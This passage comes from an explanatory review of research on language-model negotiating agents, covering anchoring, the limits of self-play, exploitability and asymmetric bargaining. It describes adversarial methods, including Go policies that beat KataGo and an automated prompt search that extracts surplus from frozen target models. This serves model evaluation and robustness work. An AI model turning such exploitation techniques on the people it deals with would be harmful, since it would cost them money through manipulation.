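Ambitious first offers also led to more failed negotiations and left the recipients less satisfied, and in the two experiments anger explained both effects. Similarly, *Winning a battle but losing the war* (Maaravi, Pazy and Ganzach, 2014) found that buyers who used an anchoring tactic made more profit in a single negotiation but less in total in a market with repeated dealings, because more talks failed and the rest took longer. Many of the language-model agents in the studies so far reached a deal nearly every time one was possible. If they don't get angry or walk out, a negotiator who opens with an ambitious offer may keep the gain without these drawbacks.

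De Haan and Linde designed an experiment to isolate anchoring, with 462 participants at Maastricht University. A producer named one price for a good, and a retailer could only accept or reject it. The producer knew its cost, between 200 and 600 points, and the retailer knew the resale price, between 600 and 1,100. Before naming a price, most producers had to say whether they would ask for more or less than a number Z. For one group, a computer drew Z at random between 0 and 1,100, and the producers knew it was random.

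This rules out the other three causes, because producers can't learn anything about the retailer from a random number, the producer makes the only offer in every treatment, and nobody has a chance to concede. The producers still asked for about 0.22 points more for every extra point in Z. Only 32 producers were in that group, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

In other groups a person chose Z, either the retailer who would accept or reject the price or that retailer's partner, who shared the profit but had no say in the decision. The producers knew that both wanted a low price, yet they followed the chosen number at least as closely as the random one. The estimated slopes were between 0.31 and 0.43, and the differences from the random group were not statistically significant. However, the senders earned no more than retailers who sent no number. De Haan and Linde suggest that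 the senders did not realise how a low number could benefit them.

Putting their result into the concession formula gives a rough estimate of how much of a price increase might be due to anchoring. Suppose the seller raises its opening offer from $95 to $110, and the buyer's first counteroffer rises by 22 cents for each extra dollar, from $65 to about $68.30. If both sides then concede equally, the final price rises by $9.15, from $80 to about $89.15. Of that increase, $7.50 comes from concession and $1.65 from anchoring. The 22-cent slope comes from final prices, not counteroffers, and nobody has shown that it holds for language models. Still, the example shows how a study that compares only opening and final prices could attribute a large effect to anchoring when most of it comes from splitting the difference.

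### A $30 change in the asking price

An experiment with language models can change the opening offer and keep everything else the same. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, with three older Gemini models as buyers of a camera. The seller opened at $550 in one version and $520 in another, and the buyer made the first offer in a third. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a larger set of test markets called AgoraBench, reports the same prices, so the two papers contain only one experiment on openings. The average prices were as follows.

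| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

All three buyers paid less when the seller opened $30 lower, by $12.50, $14.80 and $5.40. Oh and colleagues take this as evidence of anchoring. But if both sides conceded at equal rates from an unchanged counteroffer, the lower opening would reduce the price by $15, which is more than any of the buyers saved. The results can therefore be explained without anchoring, although an anchored buyer that conceded more slowly than the seller could also have produced them.

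Signalling also remains possible. The researchers chose the two openings, but as far as the buyer could tell, the price came from a seller who knew the camera's cost, and a lower asking price is a reasonable sign of a lower cost. The design does rule out first-mover advantage, because the seller opened in both versions. The buyers' first counteroffers would be more informative than the final prices. If a buyer makes a higher counteroffer to $550 than to $520, concessions can't explain the difference, because neither side has made one yet.

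The samples are also small. These papers usually used ten negotiations for each pairing of models, and the table of prices has no error bars. Failed negotiations have no price, so an opening offer that drives away some buyers changes the average among those who stay. In the same simple market, across all products, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a deal 72 per cent of the time and Gemini 1.5 Flash 62 per cent.

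Letting the buyer open helped two of the models and hurt Gemini 1.5 Flash, which paid more than it had after either of the seller's opening offers. First-mover advantage alone can't explain the higher price. Petrowsky and colleagues describe a similar hazard for people, which they call mis-anchoring. A negotiator who misjudges the other side's limit may open with a more generous offer than the other side would have asked for. Gemini 1.5 Flash may have opened too high, but the table does not include the buyers' opening offers.

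Language models do not always concede in one direction, although the formula assumes they do. In one transcript, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, offered $480 as the buyer, cut its offer to $475 and then $450, and later returned to $480 and agreed. This weakens the buyer's anchor, as Oh and colleagues point out, because a seller who sees an offer fall and then rise again has little reason to trust the next one.

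### Round numbers in self-play

In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) looked for anchoring in newer models. They used the buyer–seller game from NegotiationArena, a platform on which earlier research had found strong anchoring. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played 100 games against itself. The seller's cost varied between 20 and 40 units, the buyer's value varied between 60 and 80, and the seller always made the first offer.

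For each game, the researchers placed the opening offer and the final price on a scale where 0 is the seller's cost and 1 is the buyer's value. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if they always rise together and 0 if they show no such tendency, was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made little difference to Gemini's correlation, but Claude's rose from 0.71 at the lowest setting tested to 0.90 at the highest.

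These high rank correlations do not measure how strongly opening offers pull the final price. A rank correlation depends only on order, so it would be 1 whether each extra unit in the opening offer added a tenth of a unit or a whole unit to the final price. Simple concession would also produce a high correlation, and so would signalling if high-cost sellers opened higher and the buyers knew it.

The scale can create part of the correlation. Suppose every seller opens at 50 and every game ends at 45. If the seller's cost is 20 and the buyer's value is 60, the scaled opening is 0.75 and the scaled price is 0.625. If the cost is 40 and the value is 80, they are 0.25 and 0.125. Both scaled numbers fall, even though the opening and the price haven't changed, because the same cost and value enter both calculations.

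This is a serious concern because sellers with quite different costs tended to open at 50 or other multiples of 5. Ríos and colleagues call this tendency semantic anchoring, in which the model picks a familiar number instead of working one out from its cost. A seller with a cost of 20 that opens at 50 can gain at most 30, while one with a cost of 40 can gain only 10. The anchor here affects the party making the offer, before the other side has done anything.

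A habit of opening at 50 can also make a model look fair. The average seller's cost in these games was 30 and the average buyer's value was 70, so 50 is the midpoint for an average pair. The researchers' plot shows that many buyers accepted a price close to the opening offer. If that offer was 50, the typical deal would have split the gains about evenly without either agent trying to be fair.

In a separate test, the researchers widened the bargaining range from 10 to 90 units and ran 20 games of self-play at each width. Claude's sellers gained more than its buyers until the range reached about 50, and Gemini's until about 65. After that the buyers gained more. The researchers suggest that each model places its own subjective value on an item when selling it. A simpler possibility is that the sellers settled for a familiar amount above cost, whatever the buyer could afford. A sale at 25 above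 cost gives the seller more than half of a range of 40, exactly half of a range of 50, and less than a third of a range of 80.

An opponent that knew about these habits could exploit them. If a model's sellers nearly always open at 50, a buyer can't infer much about their cost from the opening offer, but can predict roughly where the talks will start and prepare a low counteroffer.

### When the first price outweighs the agents' priorities

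In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, model, colour, warranty, delivery date and trade-in value. Each agent had private weights specifying how much each term mattered to it. Depending on the version of the experiment, the buyer, the seller, both or neither received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, and included 100 negotiations per version.

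In 123 deals for a sedan, the final price was strongly related to the first price proposed, and only weakly related to the weight either side put on price. Those weights ought to influence the price. If the buyer cares a great deal about price and the seller cares more about a late delivery, both gain from agreeing on a low price and a late delivery. With the opposite weights, they should agree on a high price and a quick delivery.

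Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the agents anchor on the opening offer and make small adjustments from it. They plot the relationship between opening offer and final price but give no coefficient, so we can't tell how much the final price changed with each extra dollar in the opening. The agents chose their own openings, and the plots do not show which side made them. Concession would explain the pattern as well as anchoring does, and first-mover advantage could contribute.

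Signalling is a weaker explanation here than in the camera experiment. If the final price followed the opening closely and the weights only loosely, a rational opponent would probably have learned little from an opening about how much the other side cared about price. An agent might still have treated the openings as informative.

Petrowsky and colleagues found that in negotiations between people, first offers mattered less as the number of issues and the complexity grew. The car agents had ten terms to trade, but their prices still stayed close to the first one proposed. The extra terms clearly did not remove the effect, though without a coefficient we cannot tell whether it was larger than it would have been for people.

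Ignorance of the other side's priorities doesn't explain why the agents failed to trade one term for another. In their private reasoning, informed agents often identified the right priorities early on, but they didn't use this knowledge to get better deals for themselves. Telling the seller what the buyer wanted lowered the seller's average score from 0.446 to 0.402 and raised the buyer's from 0.650 to 0.719, on a scale where 0 is the worst deal an agent could accept and 1 is its ideal. With DeepSeek-R1, a model from another Chinese developer, the buyer's gain was almost the same and the seller's loss was smaller.

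The sellers mostly used the information to please the buyer. When the two sides wanted different options for the model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the term. A seller that gave up its preferred model or interior should have asked for a higher price, but on average the price differed by less than $1,000 from deals in which the buyer gave way. An agent that doesn't link its concessions to the price has few ways to move it away from the opening offer.

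Cosentino and colleagues also tried making the trades explicit by having both agents write down, before each offer, something to give and something to ask for in return. This did not bring informed agents closer to an efficient deal, and the share of their negotiations that failed rose from 13 to 20 per cent. In one example, each proposal made sense, but the agents made no progress towards a deal. The buyer offered a larger down payment for a trade-in allowance of $7,000, and the seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000.

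The instructions may have contributed to the agents' behaviour. They told both sides to pursue their own priorities and concede nothing without getting something in return, but they also mildly encouraged cooperation by telling them that "making a deal is important" and that almost any acceptable deal was better than none. The software also set each agent's walk-away point at the worst contract within its permitted ranges, so an agent had little reason to hold out for better terms.

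The instructions also contained a possible anchor. They showed both agents how to format an offer using the example of a truck at $35,000. This is the midpoint of the $25,000 to $45,000 range acceptable to both, since the buyer could pay $20,000 to $45,000 and the seller could accept $25,000 to $55,000. The researchers did not vary the example price, so its effect is unknown. An easy test of anchoring would be to change it at random between $30,000 and $40,000 and record the first price each agent proposed. The example comes from neither party, so it gives no information about the opponent, and the first price comes before any concession.

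## Why a fair deal between two copies of a model proves little

Two agents with the same habits can keep settling at $80 even if each would concede far too much to an extreme opening offer, because neither ever faces one. More generally, if two copies of a model take turns in each role, they must split the gains evenly on average, however well or badly the model negotiates.

### The symmetry argument

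The argument has three premises:

1. Both copies follow the same strategy, so the seller's average gain is the same whichever copy is selling, and the same goes for the buyer's.
2. Each copy sells as often as it buys, under the same rules about who speaks first.
3. The two gains in a deal add up to the surplus the deal creates, and a failed negotiation gives both sides nothing.

Let s be the seller's average gain and b the buyer's, counting failed talks as zero. A copy that sells half the time and buys the other half averages a gain of (s + b)/2. By the third premise, s + b is the average joint surplus the copies realise, so each copy gets half of it. The premises don't restrict the strategy, so an even average is no evidence that the strategy is good.

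Consider an agent that demands nearly everything when it opens and accepts any offer within its limit when it replies. Suppose both sides know that the seller will take no less than $60 and the buyer will pay no more than $100. When the agent opens as the seller, it asks for $99 and its copy accepts, so the seller gains $39 and the buyer gains $1. When it opens as the buyer, it offers $61 and its copy accepts, so the buyer gains $39 and the seller gains $1. The copies always reach a deal, and if they open equally often, each gains $20 on average.

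An opponent that knows this pattern can exploit it just by refusing the agent's opening offer and naming its own price. The agent asks for $99, the opponent answers with $61, and the agent, now replying, accepts. The agent gains only $1 in every game, whoever opens. Its perfectly balanced record against its copy did not reveal this weakness.

GPT-4.1-mini is a real case of the same kind, since its buyers typically took the whole surplus in the house sale. If every sale had closed at the seller's floor and the copies had swapped roles, each copy would have averaged exactly half the surplus. We can see the imbalance only because Shah and colleagues reported prices by role. Such a breakdown is useful, but it covers only sales between copies of the same model, so we can't infer from it how the model would handle a different opponent.

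Symmetry fixes how the copies divide the surplus but not how much surplus they create, so self-play can still reveal waste. If one copy holds out for $99 and the other for $61, they never trade and neither gains anything. Davidson and colleagues treat the agreement rate as the only informative number in self-play games over a single contested issue, because every model necessarily averages half the payoff in the deals it closes with itself. When both sides wanted the same outcome on an issue, GPT-4's agreements with itself captured 99 per cent of the possible payoff, while Claude 2's captured 61 per cent.

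### When every single deal is even

A defender of self-play could reply that this objection applies only to averages. If every negotiation ends at $80, lopsided deals can't be cancelling out, and the agent that accepts anything would fail that test in its first game.

An even split within each deal is stronger evidence than an even average, because it shows that a model's habits as a seller mirror its habits as a buyer. But those habits may still be bad. Suppose an agent always closes a fifth of the gap in each round, opening at $65 as the buyer and $95 as the seller. Against its copy, it agrees on $80 every time and gains $20. If it follows the same rule as the buyer against a seller who opens at $110 and concedes a third as fast, it pays $98.75 and gains $1.25.

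Self-play tests an agent only in the situations that two copies create. No copy of this agent ever opens at $110, so self-play can't show how the agent would respond to that opening. A second agent could behave in the same way, except that it slows its concessions whenever the other side concedes more slowly. Against their own copies, the two agents would make identical offers in every round, so no amount of self-play could distinguish them. Against the slow seller who opens at $110, the second agent would settle halfway between the two openings, at $87.50, and gain $12.50, ten times what the first agent gains.

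Randomness in a language model's output will sometimes produce an unusual opening, even in self-play, but it isn't biased towards the openings that would lead to the worst outcomes for the model.

### Best replies and exploitability

A test of robustness needs an opponent chosen for the damage it can do. Let u(σ, τ) be the average gain of an agent with strategy σ against an opponent with strategy τ, and let w(σ, τ) be the opponent's average gain. A best reply to σ is a strategy τ* that makes w(σ, τ) as large as possible. If v is the gain we use as a benchmark for the agent, its exploitability is

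E(σ) = v − u(σ, τ*).

The seller who gets $98.75 from the fixed-rate buyer could do better if it knew the buyer's limit, by asking for just under $100 and never moving. The initial gap of about $35 shrinks by a fifth each round, so after 16 rounds the buyer's offer is within a dollar of the asking price. If extra rounds carry no penalty, no seller can do noticeably better than this, because the buyer refuses to pay more than $100. With a benchmark of $20, the buyer's exploitability is therefore almost $20, compared with the $18.75 loss found with the first seller. Testing against any one opponent gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a more damaging opponent may exist.

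In a game such as Go, where one player's win is the other's loss, the theoretical benchmark is the minimax value, the best result a player can guarantee against any opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against KataGo, which had become superhuman through self-play. These opponents won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo but lost to human amateurs. KataGo's developer later added positions from the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Training against known attacks blocked most of them, but newly trained opponents could still win, in one case 91 per cent of the time. Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely cause, since a program that only plays its equal may not explore the positions where it is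 weak. Language models mostly don't learn to bargain through self-play, so this cause may not apply to them. The Go results do show that a program can play itself successfully an enormous number of times without discovering a serious weakness.

### What to measure the loss from

Bargaining has no very useful counterpart to the minimax benchmark. Suppose the seller will accept no less than $95 and the buyer will pay no more than $95. They trade at $95, and neither can gain by changing only its own strategy, because a seller who asked for more or a buyer who offered less would lose the deal. The two strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning works for $65, $80 or any other price in the range, so checking for equilibrium is not enough to decide whether a buyer who gains $5 has been exploited.

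Nor does it help to ask what a buyer can guarantee itself. The answer is zero, since the seller may always refuse to trade. The choice of benchmark makes a large difference to the buyer who paid $98.75:

| Benchmark for the buyer's gain | Value | Buyer's loss at $98.75 |
|---|---|---|
| What it can guarantee against any seller | $0 | None |
| Rubinstein's prediction, seller opens, δ = 0.9 | $18.95 | $17.70 |
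| Equal split | $20 | $18.75 |
| The most it could have got from this seller | Almost $40 | Almost $38.75 |

The last figure is so high because this hard-bargaining seller also keeps conceding a fixed fraction of the gap, which makes it almost as exploitable as the buyer it exploits. A buyer who offered just over $60 and never moved would get that price if it could wait long enough.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* takes its benchmark from an equilibrium for rational players who assign probabilities to whatever they can't see. The underlying theory predicts that such players will settle within two rounds whenever there is anything to gain. This is a sensible standard for a firm that wants to know how much value its agent fails to capture. But both negotiators in the study were language models, and neither had been chosen to exploit the other, so the shortfall it finds is not exploitability in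 the sense defined above.

In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) use the fair split as the baseline for negotiation. They run an agent against a pool of hostile opponents, subtract the fair gain from what each opponent gets, and average the differences. They note that this estimates the pool's advantage, not the worst case.

Their formula also counts the opponent's profit instead of the agent's loss, and the two can differ when talks fail. Suppose one opponent makes $38.75 and leaves the agent $1.25, while another drives the talks to collapse, so that neither side earns anything. The opponents' profits differ from $20 by +$18.75 and −$20, which average to about −$0.63. The agent therefore appears to have no weakness, although it did badly in both negotiations. Arumugam and colleagues penalise breakdowns in a separate term,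 so a reader needs both numbers.

Researchers can also avoid this problem by choosing games whose equilibrium they can calculate. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, does this with auctions, markets and public goods games. It compares the models' results with the equilibrium predictions and tests the models against rational and adversarial opponents. Across several settings, the models departed systematically from equilibrium. They conceded too much, gave way to anchoring and strategic pressure, and often produced inefficient outcomes even in simple games.

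These findings fit what other researchers have observed in price bargaining, but a departure from equilibrium isn't always a weakness. In a public goods game, players decide how much to put into a common pot. If each dollar in the pot returns 75 cents to each of two players, the equilibrium is to contribute nothing, because a player gets back only 75 cents of each dollar it puts in. Yet if both players contribute $10, each comes out $5 ahead. If only one contributes $10, it loses $2.50 and the free rider gains $7.50. The contributor's exploitability is $2.50 measured from the equilibrium payoff of $0, and $7.50 measured from the $5 gain under mutual contribution. Because a cooperative agent can gain $5 or lose $2.50 depending on its partner, tests against actual opponents are more informative than a comparison with the equilibrium.

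### Strangers instead of copies

The simplest step beyond self-play is to let different models bargain with each other. Davidson and colleagues did this early on with five models current in 2023. These are their results for games over a single contested issue. A model's share is the fraction of the payoff it obtained in the deals it closed.

| Model | Deals with its copy | Share with its copy | Deals with other models | Share with other models |
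|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 88% | 50% | 55% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 50% | 59% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 50% | 57% | 61% |
| Chat-bison (Google) | 35% | 50% | 49% | 45% |
| Command (Cohere) | 10% | 50% | 52% | 45% |

The second column of shares shows that GPT-3.5, which looked mediocre against itself, took the largest share from other models. Claude 2 was by far the best at closing deals with its copy but lost that lead against other models. Command nearly always failed to agree with itself but reached a deal in about half its games with others, so self-play can make a model look worse as well as better. Davidson and colleagues warn of both errors and note that self-play may overrate a model if others would exploit its willingness to cooperate.

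Across all the purely competitive games, GPT-3.5 took 68 per cent against Command and 57 per cent against GPT-4, the more capable model in general. The standard errors are eight and six percentage points respectively, so the win over GPT-4 could be due to chance. Most averages come from at least 25 runs, but GPT-4's come from about 15.

The ranking of these long-outdated models no longer matters, but the gap between the two kinds of test probably still does. In newer tests, Ríos and colleagues found that leading models settled into distinct patterns of play instead of converging on one. If each model bargains in its own way, its results against itself are a poor guide to its results against the others.

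A cross-play opponent is still much weaker than a best reply. GPT-3.5 had no special knowledge of Command and wasn't looking for its weaknesses, so the 68 per cent is only a lower bound on how much Command could lose.

### A population of strategies

An agent's results in cross-play depend on which opponents it meets and how often. Suppose negotiators in the price example can either be cooperative, closing a fifth of the gap each round, or hard, opening with an extreme offer and conceding a third as fast. Suppose also that two hard bargainers run out of time and get nothing. The average gain of the strategy in each row is then:

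| | Against a cooperative agent | Against a hard agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | $20 | $1.25 |
| Hard | $38.75 | $0 |

Self-play shows only that the cooperative agent earns $20 against a copy of itself. If everyone is cooperative, a single agent that switches to hard bargaining earns an extra $18.75, which game theorists call regret. As more agents switch, hard bargainers meet each other more often and their advantage shrinks. It disappears when only one agent in 16 is cooperative. At that point, both strategies earn about $2.42 on average, compared with the $20 a cooperative agent earns when everyone is cooperative.

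Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues apply this kind of analysis to real models in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*. Their agents divide a set of items that each side values differently. The population contains nine versions of language models, agents trained by trial and error, and agents that follow simple written rules. The researchers estimate the payoffs when these agents bargain with each other, treat the choice of agent as a game in itself, and find its equilibria. They then measure regret, the total value created, and whether either side would prefer the other's bundle. They repeatedly resample the results to gauge how uncertain the estimates are.

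OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best combination of total value and fairness, and they were also the least exploitable. A simple, rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models, which Smithline and colleagues take as an argument for adversarial evaluation. The findings also depend on which strategies are in the population. Without Tough, the Gemini and Claude models might have seemed sound, and the low exploitability of the two OpenAI models was shown only against the strategies that the researchers included.

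### An opponent that searches for profit

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, come closer to a true best reply by searching for one. They hold the target model fixed and start with a set of instructions for its opponent. Software generates variations on the instructions, plays each one against the target several times, keeps those that earn the opponent the most, and repeats the process with them. The search uses only the opponent's profit, with no list of known attacks and no judgement about whether a tactic is fair.

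In one of their games, two players divide 100 units and each has a private cost of 30, so a deal creates a surplus of 40, as in the price example. The researchers measured the opponent's average gain over 20 games before the search and 20 after. Since the two players' gains add up to 40 in a deal and zero otherwise, the target's average gain after the search could have been at most 40 minus the opponent's.

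| Target model | Opponent's gain before | Opponent's gain after | Target's gain after, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | 0.90 |

Before the search, every model got close to an even split, and the best and worst results differed by less than two units. Afterwards, the opponent took nearly the whole surplus from GPT-5.2 and more than the whole surplus from the other five models, which on average accepted less than their own costs. The even splits did not predict these differences. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, both from OpenAI, had the two best results before the search, but afterwards GPT-5.2 had the best result and GPT-OSS-120B the worst.

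The figure for GPT-5.2 is much less certain than the rest, with a 95 per cent interval from about 25 to 53. All six figures are lower bounds, because a longer search might find a more profitable opponent. But the opponent could practise against a frozen target without limit. Someone who buys access to the same commercial model can do much of that, but may not know the private instructions the target's principal has written.

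Part of the damage comes from targets making the crude error of accepting shares below their cost of 30, which the rules allowed. If the software had refused such shares, no target could have made a loss. The opponent could still have taken almost all of the surplus of 40, leaving the target barely better off than with no deal.

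## Unequal agents: differences in model, role and information

An agent can lose money to an opponent that has never looked for its weaknesses. The opponent may only need a better model or the ability to wait longer. Negotiation is called asymmetric play when the two sides differ in a way that could affect the terms.

The buyer and seller in the $60–$100 example can differ in at least four ways. The seller's agent may run on a more capable model. The agents have different roles, since one sells and the other buys, and one has to speak first. The buyer may know that the item cost $60, while the seller has to guess what it is worth to the buyer. The seller may be able to wait a month when the buyer needs the item by Friday. These differences can exist without hostility, and even two copies of the same model differ in role.

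Separating these differences is useful because they have different remedies. A principal can pay for a better model or tell its agent to be patient, but a firm that needs to buy steel can't choose to be the seller.

### An office market with two models

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the effect of an agent's model with real people and real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each received $100. Claude briefly interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain, and their answers became the agents' instructions. For a week the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without asking the employees for approval.

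The company ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, so people with Opus should not have had systematically better things to sell. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and participants then exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and a folding bike.

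The main results are below. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model made none.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Seller's price, 44 items sold by each model in turn | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Seller's price, allowing for the buyer's model | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
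| Buyer's price, allowing for the seller's model | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The last two estimates use all 782 deals in the four markets and compare prices for the same item. The average price was $20.05 and the median was $12, so $2.45 is about 12 per cent of the average price.

These two effects nearly cancel, so if both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the estimated price rises by only 23 cents. Each person has a reason to upgrade whatever the other does, but the price advantage mostly disappears once everybody has upgraded. The extra deals could still make a general upgrade worthwhile, unless the Opus agents were just taking deals from Haiku agents in the same market. The real market, where every agent was Opus, had slightly fewer deals than the average of 196 across the four markets, which gives no sign that upgrading everybody leads to more deals.

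The simple averages show a larger gap. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 difference is more than twice the effect of the buyer's model estimated in the same-item comparison. But the pairings traded different goods, and a pairing that traded more bikes and fewer books would have a higher average price for that reason alone. In the real market, where both sides were Opus, deals averaged about $21.50, so these averages can differ by about $3 even when the models are the same.

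A Haiku agent sold the broken folding bike for $38, and an Opus agent sold it to the same buyer for $65. In one all-Opus exchange, the seller opened at about $75, the buyer offered $55, and they split the difference. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku, but Opus had asked for $60 and Haiku for $40, and several interested buyers then bid up the Opus listing. Some of Opus's advantage may therefore come from naming a higher first price or finding keener buyers, which is useful to a principal but isn't quite the same as bargaining better. Anthropic warns that its estimates may be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities.

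### What the participants noticed

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus agents' deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku agents' deals 4.06. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction was 0.2 points higher with Opus, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An average near 4 is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks, because deals that seemed unfair to the buyer and deals that seemed unfair to the seller would cancel out. The rankings are more informative: participants saw their results from all four markets and ranked them by preference. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one. With so few people, this split is compatible with no preference or a fairly strong one for Opus.

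Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. They may also have had little reason to care. Someone choosing between two bundles of goods probably thinks more about whether they got the snowboard than about a couple of dollars on the price of a book. A firm making thousands of purchases would care about 12 per cent, but it might not notice the disadvantage either, because it would never see the price the other model would have negotiated.

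### Aggressive instructions and asking prices

Some participants wanted a friendly agent, and others gave instructions such as "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude classified each interview as aggressive or not. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether an item sold. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, but this difference was not significant either.

Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more for what they sold, but they had also stated asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic allowed for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant. (A footnote describes the outcome in that calculation as the fraction of the gap between asking and minimum price, which is hard to square with an answer in dollars.)

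This result doesn't show that hard bargaining is useless, because a high asking price is one of the main ways to bargain hard, and holding it fixed leaves mostly the seller's tone to compare. The participants also chose their own instructions, and the aggressive ones may have had different goods to sell. Anthropic points out that the result is in some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform.

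The sample limits all of these findings. The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that makes the agents. They traded with colleagues, one of whom told Claude it was important to be thought of as nice, and spent money the company had given them. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Both models came from one developer, so the price effects don't show how two firms' models would fare against each other.

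### More value and a more unequal division

Project Deal's prices cannot show whether better agents also create more value, because a higher price benefits the seller at the buyer's expense. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) tested this in more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. The agents divided a set of items, bargained over a treaty, or decided together which public projects to fund. The researchers ranked the models by LMArena rating, which is based on people's votes between pairs of answers.

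As capability rose, the agents created more joint value, but the stronger ones also took more from the weaker ones. The shift from fair to exploitative play occurred within the capability range of current leading models.

The two effects can coexist, as in the earlier example where delivery is worth 7 points to A and 3 to B, and warranty is worth 3 to A and 7 to B. Suppose two weak agents split both issues evenly, and A's principal then upgrades to an agent that spots the better trade.

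| Deal | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both issues split evenly | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| A gets delivery, B gets warranty | 7.0 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| A gets delivery and a fifth of the warranty issue | 7.6 | 5.6 | 13.2 |
| A gets delivery and half of the warranty issue | 8.5 | 3.5 | 12.0 |

The last two deals both create more value than the even split, and both give A more than B. But B's 5.6 in one is more than it got against a weak opponent, while its 3.5 in the other is less. We can't tell which outcome is typical from the finding that capability raises both efficiency and extraction. Zhang and colleagues say only that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee that everyone will be better off.

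A Princeton senior thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), measures exploitation against a fair baseline. The baseline is the Nash bargaining solution for items and treaties, and Lindahl cost sharing for public projects, in which those who value a project more pay more of its cost. In the table, the Nash solution gives each side 7, so B would count as exploited at either 5.6 or 3.5.

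Treaty bargaining was more stable than the other two games when agents differed in capability, though the thesis found signs of exploitation both there and in the division of items. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found that more capability did not always mean a better result at high levels of competition.

Letting models reason for longer also did not reliably improve their bargaining. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* similarly reports that with more reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached deals more quickly, but the division of the surplus stayed about the same. An LMArena rating also reflects which answers people like, so it is at best a rough measure of bargaining ability.

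### A forecast that only the buyer has

In the supply-chain game of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the buyer and seller differ in what they know. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment. A unit costs the seller $30 to make, and the buyer can resell it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 or 40 units, with a standard deviation of 10 in either case.

The best order equals average demand. The last unit then has an even chance of selling for $60, so its expected revenue just covers its $30 cost. Demand sometimes falls short and any excess is lost, so an order of 80 sells about 76 units on average and an order of 40 sells about 36.

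| Demand | Best order | Expected revenue | Production cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | $4,561 | $2,400 | $2,161 |
| Low | 40 | $2,161 | $1,200 | $961 |

A buyer with high demand may gain by pretending that demand is low. If the seller believes whatever it hears and the parties split the surplus evenly, an honest high-demand buyer gains about $1,080. If it claims low demand instead, it orders 40 units for $1,680 and is almost certain to resell them for $2,400, so it gains only $720. But if such a buyer is in a hurry and can expect only 13 per cent of the surplus, it gains $281 by being honest and $364 by lying. On these simplified assumptions, lying is more profitable whenever the buyer's share would be below about 20 per cent.

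A rational seller would expect this. The study's benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which a seller who moves first makes an offer that a high-demand buyer accepts and a low-demand buyer counters, so the reply reveals the buyer's demand. Deals take 1.25 rounds on average.

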